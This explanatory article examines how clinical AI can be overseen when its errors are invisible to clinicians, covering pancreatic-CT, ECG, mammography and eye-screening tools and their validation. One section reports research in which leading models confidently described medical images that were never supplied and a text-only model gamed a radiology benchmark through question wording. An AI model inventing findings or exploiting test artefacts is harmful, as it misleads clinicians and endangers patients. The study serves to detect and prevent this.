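# How clinical AI oversight handles errors that no clinician could detect

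## What is an error that no clinician could detect?

Some medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems detect signals in scans, heart traces and patient records that clinicians cannot see. The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is for a clinician to check the output before acting on it, which only works if the clinician can tell a right output from a wrong one. An undetectable error is a wrong output that a competent clinician could not recognise as wrong from the information available at the time of the decision, however carefully they checked.

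A radiologist might see a normal pancreas on the abdominal CT scan of a patient with newly diagnosed diabetes and unexplained weight loss. An AI system might then analyse the texture of the same tissue, find a pattern associated with early pancreatic cancer, and flag the scan. The radiologist might look again closely and still see nothing abnormal. Such software exists, at least in research. In April 2026, BMJ Group announced results for one system, REDMOD, on scans that radiologists had passed as clear.

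The radiologist can't tell from the screen whether the flag is right. They could suggest closer follow-up, molecular imaging, or an endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample. But Ajit Goenka of the Mayo Clinic, senior author of the REDMOD study, acknowledges in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that nobody has yet defined the steps for adjudicating such a flag. Mammography and low-dose CT screening have such steps for borderline findings.

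### The basic measures

Whether the flag is right depends on the ground truth, the patient's actual condition or outcome. Researchers seldom observe that directly, so they choose a test, expert panel or follow-up as their best stand-in, called the reference standard. REDMOD's developers counted patients as cancer-free if they had not developed the disease up to three years later. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes a breast-imaging study by Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues, which relied on pathology for women with cancer and on one year of follow-up for women without it. Under a one-year rule, a woman whose tumour surfaces in month fourteen is recorded as cancer-free.

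Suppose 10,000 patients like the one above have the scan, and 1% of them (an assumed round figure) have a pancreatic cancer that nobody can see yet. With the accuracy that GI & Hepatology News gives for REDMOD, the counts come out like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 1,871 | 1,944 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 8,029 | 8,056 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, here 73 of 100. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 8,029 of 9,900, or 81.1%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 73 of 1,944, or under 4%. It falls as the condition gets rarer. If 10% of these patients had cancer, the same software would have a positive predictive value of 30%. This is why Goenka's caution that his test set held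 more cancer than a real clinic would see matters so much. The radiologist can therefore infer from these statistics that the flag is probably a false alarm, but not whether this particular patient has cancer.

### Three kinds of error

Some errors are visible in the material but were missed. For *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues (2022) collected 60 CT scans from the three years before a pancreatic cancer diagnosis, leaving out patients whose original report clearly noted a mass. They mixed these with 235 scans from people who stayed free of the disease and showed them all to two radiologists who did not know which were which. The radiologists suspected a mass in 31 and 30 of the cancer scans, and in only 3 and 2 of the others, so about half of the cancer scans contained something to find.

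AI systems also make errors that clinicians can see. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Eight were obvious on the earlier screening images when radiologists looked again. The AI marked the correct spot in five of them, marked the wrong spot in two, and gave the last a low risk score. A radiologist could in principle have corrected those three errors from the images alone, so they do not count as undetectable.

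Other errors can't be detected at the time but can be checked later, by waiting or by doing another test. The flagged pancreas is an example, because a tissue sample might show cancer next week, or a tumour might appear on a scan in a year. A sample with cancer in it confirms the flag at once, but a clean one may only mean that the test missed a very small growth. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) likewise warn that in breast screening, further investigation does not always find the cancer, even when the AI marks the right place.

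Some errors can never be checked in a single patient, because treatment, or its absence, hides what would otherwise have happened. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma while doctors and relatives decide whether to continue life support. If a model predicts no recovery and the doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the death is not evidence that the prediction was right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,497 such patients. In 1,429 cases (57%), a decision to limit treatment or another terminal event, such as organ failure, made it impossible to know whether the patient would have recovered.

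Three to five experts had reviewed each of those 1,429 cases and estimated, on a seven-step scale, the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Shen and colleagues use these estimates but do not call them ground truth, since experts who disagree may be facing a question whose answer cannot be recovered. The older shortcut of treating every such death as a failure to recover is worse, because a model trained that way largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. Shen and colleagues also found that models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give substantially different probabilities for the rest, so a good score on the checkable patients is weak evidence that a model is right about the others.

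Treatment can also hide an unnecessary diagnosis. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. If a surgeon removes a tumour of this kind, the patient ends up healthy, just as they would after a life-saving operation. According to the review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025), doctors cannot distinguish overdiagnosed conditions from harmful ones at early diagnosis, so they manage all screen-detected conditions alike. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) write in *Screening and overdiagnosis* that overdiagnosis is rarely identifiable in an individual and hard to quantify precisely even across a population.

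Acting on a prediction can even make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and the centre treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have a better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who were benefiting.

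In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. If the fast group doesn't receive radiotherapy, its survival drops to 20%. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though more patients die. A randomised trial of the whole policy could reveal the harm on average, but a clinician couldn't detect it from any single patient's record.

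### Why a miss is harder to find than a false alarm

After a false alarm, doctors know which patient to test further, but after a miss they don't. In the table above, the 27 patients with an unflagged cancer are among 8,056 unflagged results that all look alike, about one in 300. Investigating every flagged patient takes 1,944 work-ups and finds 73 cancers. Finding the remaining 27 would take another 8,056 work-ups.

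American mammography rules build in this asymmetry. The text reproduced in Health Imaging's *FDA allows multiple mammo facilities to combine outcomes audits* requires each facility to review outcome data for all its mammograms, but specifies follow-up for "all positive mammograms". Other cancers enter the audit if they "subsequently become known to the facility". Much of medicine relies on this kind of selective verification, in which mainly the flagged patients get the test that reveals the true answer.

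Even when clinicians can test further, they may not know whether they should. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, which discusses a 2026 review of commercial breast-screening tools, says it is unclear how clinicians should respond to a high risk score when the mammogram shows no abnormality. More imaging might find a cancer early, but it might equally lead to unnecessary procedures or overdiagnosis.

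### How screening programmes already sort their errors

Breast screening services were already classifying errors by visibility before AI. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened in England develop an interval cancer. Under the official English guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), at least two reviewers independently read the old screening images before they see the images from the diagnosis, then compare the two sets. If every reviewer would have recalled the woman, the case is "unsatisfactory" (about 7% of cases) and the service has a legal duty of candour towards her. If the signs show only in hindsight, or the reviewers disagree, it is "satisfactory with learning points" (about 13%). If the old images look normal or benign, it is "satisfactory" (about 80%).

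Those shares depend a lot on who reviews the mammograms and how. Radiologists found nothing visible in 61% of 429 Swedish interval cancers in the study by Lång and colleagues, and in 41% of the 46 that Moshina and colleagues reviewed in Norway. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 69% for 119 Swiss cases. Screening intervals and imaging methods differed between the studies, and reviewers who know that every woman had cancer tend to classify more cases as missed. Units within England also classified their cases differently, according to a national survey cited in *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020).

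In *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer*, Mohamed, Umar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pancreatic cancer. Among 600 patients at two English hospital trusts, 46 had a scan 3 to 18 months before diagnosis that did not diagnose the cancer. Reviewers found a missed lesion in 12 of the 46 (26%) and nothing suspicious in 25 (54%), though the second group includes scans too poor to rule cancer out. Ten of the 12 missed lesions looked potentially removable on the earlier scan, but only four still did at diagnosis.

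The English "satisfactory" class includes both tumours that did not yet exist and tumours that were present but invisible. This difference matters for judging AI. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), by a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) team led by Tiffany Yu and Hannah Milch, separates the two. The team searched 184,935 screening mammograms and identified 148 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a negative result. At least three breast radiologists classified each cancer. The team then ran Transpara, a commercial AI tool, on the earlier mammograms and counted a risk score of 8 or more out of 10 as a flag. The flag rates for the last two classes below come from UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers*.

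| Class | What the radiologists concluded | Share of the 148 cancers | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reading error | Visible, but missed or misread | 17% | 90% |
| Minimal signs, actionable | Subtle, but could reasonably have prompted action | 26% | 89% |
| Minimal signs, non-actionable | Probably too subtle to prompt action | 22% | 72% |
| Occult | Invisible on the mammogram | 24% | 69% |
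| True interval | Not present at screening, developed later | 6% | about 50% |

Technical faults explained the other 5%. The AI managed to score 131 of the 148 mammograms.

The table shows that the AI flagged two-thirds of the examinations with invisible cancers, but a flag applies to the whole examination. When the researchers checked where the AI had placed its marks in the occult cases, it had marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time. In RSNA's account of her study, Bahl says that crediting an AI for any positive examination, wherever its mark falls, may inflate its sensitivity. Her team counted only the cancers the AI located correctly, which were 73 of 224, or 32.6%.

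Flags are also common. Lång and colleagues explain that in an earlier version of the same software, each of the ten scores covers roughly a tenth of all screening mammograms. If that still held for the version used at UCLA, about 30% of all women screened would score 8 or higher. Only about nine women had true interval cancers, so the 50% figure for them is unreliable. Since those tumours were not there to be seen, the software can at best have picked out breasts at higher risk.

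Still, some marks fall on real cancers that experts cannot see. An earlier Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, included 120 interval cancers whose screening mammograms had received the top AI score. The AI correctly located 93 of them. Radiologists found nothing on the mammogram in 37 of those 93 cases, even in hindsight. Moshina and colleagues, using a newer version on three-dimensional mammograms, found just one such case among 46. Their 46 also included low-scoring examinations, so the two rates are not directly comparable, and it remains unclear how often this happens. But a radiologist who dismissed one of those 37 marks because nothing was visible would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the error from the image.

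### The three layers of oversight

Clinical AI normally has three layers of oversight: a regulator examines many products before sale, clinicians review individual outputs, and post-market surveillance tracks safety and performance in use. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a summary of work by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, adds testing by hospitals in their own wards and describes clinicians as the last line of defence. In its guidance, the FDA accordingly expects clinicians to be able to "review the basis for each recommendation" and apply their own judgment.

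A reviewing clinician who is rushed or trusts the software too readily can miss an error that is visible in the material, but somebody can still find it by reading the images again. If the error is invisible but checkable, even a careful clinician will miss it. Researchers can catch it in studies before approval if they wait long enough for the true answers. Surveillance can also catch it if someone connects a later diagnosis with the old output, but that connection is easily missed. Mohamed and colleagues think their count of missed pancreatic cancers is too low, because patients diagnosed at another hospital may never have appeared in the local records.

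Errors hidden by treatment can get past all three layers of oversight. An approval study that measures accuracy can score predictions only for patients with known outcomes. The clinician at the bedside has nothing to compare the prediction with. A surveillance team that monitors accuracy may record a self-fulfilling prediction as a success.

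## Where does medical AI see more than clinicians do?

Errors that no clinician could detect matter in practice only if AI reads signals that clinicians can't, which it seems to do in a few narrow tasks. The evidence is easy to overstate because a headline may include the number of cancers an AI caught but omit the number of healthy people it flagged.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans that look normal

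REDMOD, the pancreas software from the opening example, is meant for patients doctors already have some reason to scan. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) explains that new diabetes can be an early effect of pancreatic cancer, and that British guidelines recommend urgent abdominal imaging when it comes with unexplained weight loss. But those scans often look normal.

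Sovanlal Mukherjee, Ajit Goenka and their colleagues published their test of REDMOD in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. They collected 219 CT scans that radiologists had read as clear, all from people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years later. For comparison, they used 1,243 scans from people who stayed free of the disease.

The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes software that automatically outlines the pancreas and calculates 968 numerical features of the image inside the outline. It keeps the 40 features that carry the most information and overlap the least, then uses a combination of two standard statistical models to turn them into a risk score. Nine in ten of these 40 came from images that the software had first passed through wavelet filters, which separate fine texture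 from coarse. The filtered features gave an area under the curve of 0.82, against 0.74 for unfiltered ones. So the useful information seems to lie in texture at several scales, which radiologists don't measure.

The team trained the software on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493, which included 63 from people who later had cancer. REDMOD flagged 46 of those 63 scans (73%), a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two radiologists who read the same scans without AI flagged 39% on average. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists flagged 23%, although GI & Hepatology News notes that this group was small. REDMOD's overall rate of 73% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 79%.

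Sensitivity alone can't show that REDMOD is better, since software that flagged everyone would catch every cancer. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that REDMOD correctly cleared 81.1% of the people without cancer, while the radiologists cleared 92.2% on average, so REDMOD raised false alarms more than twice as often.

If the radiologists had flagged extra scans at random until their false alarm rate matched REDMOD's 19%, they would have caught about 46% of the cancers, far below REDMOD's 73%. They would presumably have done better by choosing scans that looked slightly odd, so the real gap is probably smaller. A fairer comparison would set REDMOD's threshold to match the radiologists' false alarm rate and then count the cancers it catches.

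REDMOD's specificity also varied between datasets. It was 81.3% in a group of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% in a public set of 80 patients from the US National Institutes of Health. The table below applies the most favourable figure (rounded to 88%) and the radiologists' figures to the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 1% of them with cancer. The last column gives the result for the mix of patients in the test set, where 63 of 493 had cancer.

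| | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | The same share in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDMOD at 81.1% specificity | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% | 36% |
| REDMOD at 88% specificity | 73 | 1,188 | 5.8% | 47% |
| Radiologists at 92.2% specificity | 39 | 772 | 4.8% | 42% |

At 1% prevalence, a flag from REDMOD is about as likely to be right as a radiologist's suspicion. REDMOD finds nearly twice as many of the cancers but raises more than twice as many false alarms. The last column supports Goenka's warning about the test set's high share of cancers.

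Goenka presents the software as a way to choose people for closer follow-up, not as a diagnostic test. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer reports that adding the AI analysis to other risk factors might raise a patient's estimated three-year risk from 3% to between 12% and 15%. The published accuracy figures roughly support this. Starting from 3%, a flagged patient would have a risk of about 11% at the lower specificity and 15% at the higher one. An unflagged patient would still have a risk of about 1%.

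The comparison with radiologists has limits too. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that the two readers were abdominal radiologists with three years of experience after residency, so we don't know from this study how REDMOD would compare with people who have read pancreas scans for decades. The two readers also flagged 39% of scans that other radiologists had passed as clear, about five times the rate at which they flagged healthy people. Some of the "invisible" cancers evidently left traces that a suspicious reader could notice. But even if REDMOD caught every cancer that a typical reader caught, it must also have caught another 34% of the cancers, which the reader missed.

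For those patients, the radiologist has nothing to check. REDMOD scores the whole pancreas and doesn't mark a spot, because there was no visible lesion to train it on. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) says that researchers are still investigating whether the signal comes from where the tumour later appears. The FDA has not approved REDMOD for clinical use. A prospective trial, AI-PACED, is enrolling people with new diabetes and high risk scores to measure detection, false alarms and patient outcomes.

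Earlier models from the same line of research had scored higher than REDMOD. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (Khan, Belhaj and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.98 for a texture-based model that read scans experts had considered normal, and 0.91 for a later neural network. REDMOD, which its developers tested with about six healthy people for every cancer, reached 0.82. The datasets differ, so these figures don't establish that performance declined, but the lowest came from the test designed to most closely resemble clinical practice.

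### Heart disease in an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It doesn't show the valves or chambers, so doctors diagnose structural heart disease, such as a narrowed valve or a weakened heart muscle, with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. But structural disease can indirectly affect the electrical signal. According to *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a narrowed aortic valve makes the heart pump against higher pressure, which changes the size of its chambers and the way electrical impulses travel through it. Doctors have long looked for the resulting signs on ECGs, with limited success. A neural network can learn fainter patterns from many ECGs paired with the same patients' ultrasound results.

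EchoNext, which Timothy Poterucha and his colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, works this way. Its developers used more than a million such pairs from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. They then compared it with cardiologists:

| Who read the ECGs | Accuracy |
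|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64% |
| Cardiologists who also saw EchoNext's risk score | 69% |
| EchoNext alone | 77% |

The first and last figures come from TechTarget, and the middle one from Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so the table can't show which of the two the software reduced. ICNS, a Spanish site that covered the study, reports that the cardiologists didn't have the patient's history or a physical examination, as they would in a clinic. The study therefore shows that EchoNext gets more information from the tracing than cardiologists do, but not whether it would be more accurate than a cardiologist who also had that information.

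The middle row complicates the idea that a clinician should check the output. The cardiologists improved when they saw the score, but would have improved more by simply adopting it. AJMC (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this result "warrants further exploration". Other experiments also found that clinicians' review can lower an AI's accuracy, and a later section examines why.

EchoNext's developers also ran it silently, scoring patients without showing anyone the results. Medical Dialogues reports that among more than 84,000 patients who had not had heart imaging, EchoNext could have flagged nearly 2,000 cases of structural disease that doctors missed. That number must be partly an estimate, since nobody can confirm structural disease in a patient who never has an ultrasound. A small pilot study gives firmer evidence. Of the participants EchoNext rated as high risk, 73% had structural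 heart disease that nobody had recognised.

This positive predictive value is far above REDMOD's roughly 4%, partly because structural heart disease is much more common than early pancreatic cancer. A cardiologist who can't see what EchoNext detected can order an ultrasound, which usually settles the question at little risk to the patient, but there is no such quick and safe check for a REDMOD flag.

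### Better reasoning from the same facts

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also outperform doctors at diagnosing patients from written records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-room experiment in which OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians diagnosed 76 real patients at a Boston hospital, using only the text of the medical record. Two other physicians scored the answers and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The table shows how often o1 and each attending physician named the exact diagnosis or something very close.

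| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. By admission, its lead over the better physician had nearly disappeared. With 76 patients and two physicians, the exact margins are uncertain, and the scorers gave the same quality rating only 54% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, made a bolder claim in its title than the version *Science* published. Newer models have since replaced o1, so its scores are better read as a lower bound for current models.

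The physicians had the same facts as o1, which matters for oversight. If the model suggests a blood clot in the lung because the patient has a fast pulse, low oxygen and a recently broken leg, a doctor can check each fact in the record and judge whether the conclusion follows. Brodeur and colleagues also scored how well models and doctors set out their reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages. An early version of o1 received full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, and attending physicians did so on 28 of 80.

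Someone with enough time and knowledge can find the mistake in a bad argument, though a doctor may still miss it, especially if the argument is well written. A radiologist can't find the flaw in a REDMOD score, however much time and knowledge they have. Despite its lead elsewhere, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss, or on six older test cases that had never been public.

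A language model that also reads images blurs the distinction between reasoning and perception. It can write a fluent explanation that cites a shadow on the scan, and the doctor has to decide whether the shadow is there and whether it influenced the answer.

### When the hidden signal is the wrong one

Software that detects patterns people can't see will also detect patterns that have nothing to do with the disease. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and her colleagues reported that AI models could infer patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do by eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* describes a neural network that predicts a person's age and sex from an ECG alone. People whose predicted age was higher than their real age were more likely to die during follow-up, so the prediction partly reflected their health.

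Such signals become a problem when a model relies on them instead of signs of the disease. If the patients with cancer in a training set are older than those without it, a model can score above chance by estimating age from the image, even if it has learned nothing about tumours. Members of a racial group with less access to diagnostic tests would have fewer recorded diagnoses, so a model that could infer race might learn to give them lower risk scores. A clinician looking at the image could not tell that the model was doing either.

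Age differences could explain some of REDMOD's result, since the texture of the pancreas changes as people get older. BMJ Group says that the researchers matched people with and without cancer by age, sex and scan date, but also gives average ages of 69 for those with cancer and 64 for those without. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of ten years (an assumption), age alone would produce an area under the curve of about 0.64, where 0.5 is pure chance. REDMOD's was 0.82, so age can't explain the whole result.

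Treatment can also leave a shortcut in the image. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain through the chest wall. If many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" were taken after treatment, a model can learn to recognise the drain. It will do well on a test set of similar X-rays but fail on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. A radiologist who sees the drain still can't see that the model is relying on it.

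In the most extreme shortcut, a model answers questions about an image without seeing it. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on its public questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, this model beat every leading AI model that could see the images, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned to exploit the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark's makers had built them.

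Asadi and colleagues tested leading commercial models by asking about images without supplying them. Without further instructions, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When repeatedly asked to diagnose absent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards serious illness, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. If a photograph failed to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore return a cancer warning with a convincing description of the mole.

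Across six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual score without images, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. To correct for this, the researchers deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed roughly three-quarters of the questions. On a microscopy benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%.

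That drop exaggerates the problem. The benchmark offers five answers per question, so blind guessing should score about 20%, and GPT-5.1 ended up below that. Deleting the questions a model gets right without the image also removes lucky guesses and questions it could have answered from the image, so the model is bound to look bad on those that remain. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute. The ranking of the models also changed on two of the three benchmarks they cleaned, which is better evidence than the drop that the original scores had been measuring something besides vision.

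Beating radiologists on a test is therefore weak evidence that software sees more than they do, unless somebody has also checked what information the software used. None of this shows that REDMOD or EchoNext relies on a shortcut. Neither answers written questions, so neither can pick up clues from the wording.

### Telling a real signal from a shortcut

The most direct way to check whether a model uses a supposed signal is to remove it. If the model performs as well without the scan, or with the organ of interest blacked out, it was not using the organ. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. So a test that announces the missing image will underestimate how well a model can do without it. In daily use, a second program can run the same comparison as a safeguard,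 checking whether the answer changes when the image is removed. In a companion study on heart imaging, such a system stopped the models from inventing images and preserved their diagnostic accuracy.

REDMOD calculates its features only inside the outline of the pancreas, so it can't rely on drains, labels or anything else outside it. It could still rely on differences between scanners, because a scanner's settings affect the texture of every organ. To check for this, researchers need to test it on patients from other hospitals, where a biological signal should keep working but a shortcut that depends on local equipment or habits should not.

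Some ECG models still perform well on patients from other places. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes one that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Its area under the curve was 0.96 in the original study and 0.922 when researchers tried it on patients in Bern, Oxford and Seoul. Khan and colleagues report a much larger drop for a model that predicts pancreatic cancer from diagnostic codes in health records. Its area under the curve fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when researchers moved it between the Danish and American health systems, and it needed retraining.

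So far, REDMOD's developers have reported outside results only for specificity. Those results show that the software doesn't raise many more false alarms elsewhere. The 73% sensitivity comes from scans that the team set aside from its own collection. That collection spans several hospitals, but if its cancer scans differ from the others for some reason besides cancer, the training and test sets will both contain that difference.

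Testing in other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that works everywhere, such as age. Evaluators can check for such shortcuts by testing whether the score still separates people who develop cancer from those who don't when all of them are the same age and sex and were scanned on similar machines for similar reasons.

REDMOD's sensitivity fell little on older scans. It was 75% for scans taken three to twelve months before diagnosis, 75% for those from the year before that, and 68% for older ones. If REDMOD were detecting a growing tumour, its sensitivity ought to fall steadily, as the radiologists' did. When patients had two scans taken some months apart, REDMOD also gave the same answer for both in 90% to 92% of cases. Goenka's explanation is that pancreatic cancer begins to develop 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so the tissue may already look different long before there is a mass. But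 a lasting trait that makes someone prone to the disease, or merely goes along with being older, would give the same steady result.

The two explanations have different consequences for a patient. If the signal comes from a cancer that is already present, an endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample might find it. If it reflects a general tendency, the sample will usually show no cancer, and the patient may need years of monitoring. Knowing whether the signal sits where the tumour later appears would help decide between the two explanations, but Mayo's work on location is unfinished.

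After all of these checks, the software still has to be tested on unselected patients in routine care. A pilot study has begun to do this for EchoNext, and AI-PACED is meant to do the same for REDMOD. Randomised trials can then compare patients' health, as MASAI did for AI-supported breast screening in Sweden. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that, in trials in routine care so far, AI-read ECGs have led to more early diagnoses. Over the period the trials covered, they did not lead to fewer deaths, fewer hospital stays for heart failure or more patients starting the recommended drugs.

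## How can an AI be validated when experts are not the standard?

Most studies of medical AI score the software against what experts say about the same images or records. This works while the experts are more accurate than the software. It stops working once the software might be more accurate, because every disagreement counts against the software even when the experts are wrong. Such a study can show at most that an AI matches experts.

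### The ceiling set by expert labels

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them are ill. A panel of experts reads the scans with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The panel correctly labels 80 of the ill patients, misses 20, and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 healthy people as ill. Researchers who treat these labels as the truth then count 125 patients as ill and 875 as healthy.

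A perfect AI would flag exactly the 100 patients who are ill. Only 80 of them are among the 125 people the panel labelled ill. The other 45 are healthy but count as misses, so the AI's apparent sensitivity is 64%. The 20 ill patients the panel overlooked count as false alarms, so its apparent specificity is 97.7% (855 of 875). An AI that copied all of the panel's mistakes would score 100% on both measures.

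| Software | True sensitivity | True specificity | Sensitivity against the panel | Specificity against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 100% | 64% | 97.7% |
| AI that copies the panel's mistakes | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| AI as accurate as the panel, with unrelated mistakes | 80% | 95% | 53% | 93.3% |

The two imperfect programs are equally accurate, but their apparent sensitivities differ by 47 percentage points. Scoring a program against a panel measures how often the two agree, which reflects the program's accuracy only when the panel is nearly always right.

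The problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer, because a perfect AI's apparent sensitivity equals the panel's positive predictive value. If 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill instead of 100, the same panel would label about 58 people as ill, of whom 8 would be ill. A perfect AI would then appear to have a sensitivity of 14%. Diseases are rare in most screening programmes, so panels need a very high specificity before their labels are useful for validating an AI.

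Software for reading photographs of the eye reached the limit of what expert labels can measure years ago. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite a laboratory study in which their program had an area under the curve of 0.98. Because the experts' labels varied, the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish that score from the score of an algorithm that was always right. They needed a better reference standard to measure any further improvement.

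### More experts

The simplest improvement is to have several experts vote on each case or discuss their disagreements. If three readers each have the panel's accuracy from the example and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 99%. Measured against this vote, a perfect AI's apparent sensitivity rises from 64% to 93%. However, every case then takes three specialists' time.

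But readers' mistakes are often correlated. If the 20 overlooked patients have scans on which no human could find anything, all three readers will miss all 20, the vote will be unanimous, and discussion won't help. Adjudication removes errors caused by tiredness, haste or a single reader's habits, but not errors that no reader could detect.

The grading rules also affect the result. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that a Dutch study of the eye software IDx-DR found a sensitivity from 79% to 91% and a specificity from 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard used.

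### A stronger test

Researchers can get past the limits of expert judgment by giving the reference standard more information than the AI gets. Abràmoff and colleagues did this in their trial of IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. IDx-DR analyses photographs taken in a primary care office for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. It reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No clinician checks the images or the result, so nearly all the assurance has to come from validation beforehand.

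The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye for the AI. Certified photographers then took wide three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to measure retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the AI's output. The centre read the OCT scans separately.

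The AI flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease by the photographic standard. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. These best estimates exceeded targets of 85% and 82.5%, as Abràmoff and colleagues report, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below 85%. The formal test used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%, which the AI clearly passed.

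An almost identical version had scored 97% in the laboratory, where experts labeled the same flat photographs the AI saw. Some of the ten-point drop came from the stronger standard, which could reveal swelling that flat photographs don't show. The rest probably came from less skilled photography and less narrowly selected patients, but the trial can't separate these causes.

In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly with a lens and a light had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against this standard. If the trial had used such examinations as its reference standard, many of the AI's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

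Photographs can also miss swelling at the centre of the retina. The OCT scans showed it in 19 people, but the expert readers had identified it from the photographs in only 6 of them. The AI flagged 16 of the 19, including 10 of the 13 whose swelling only the OCT scans had shown. However, the AI reports one overall result for retinopathy and swelling together, so it may have been responding to other damage in the same eyes.

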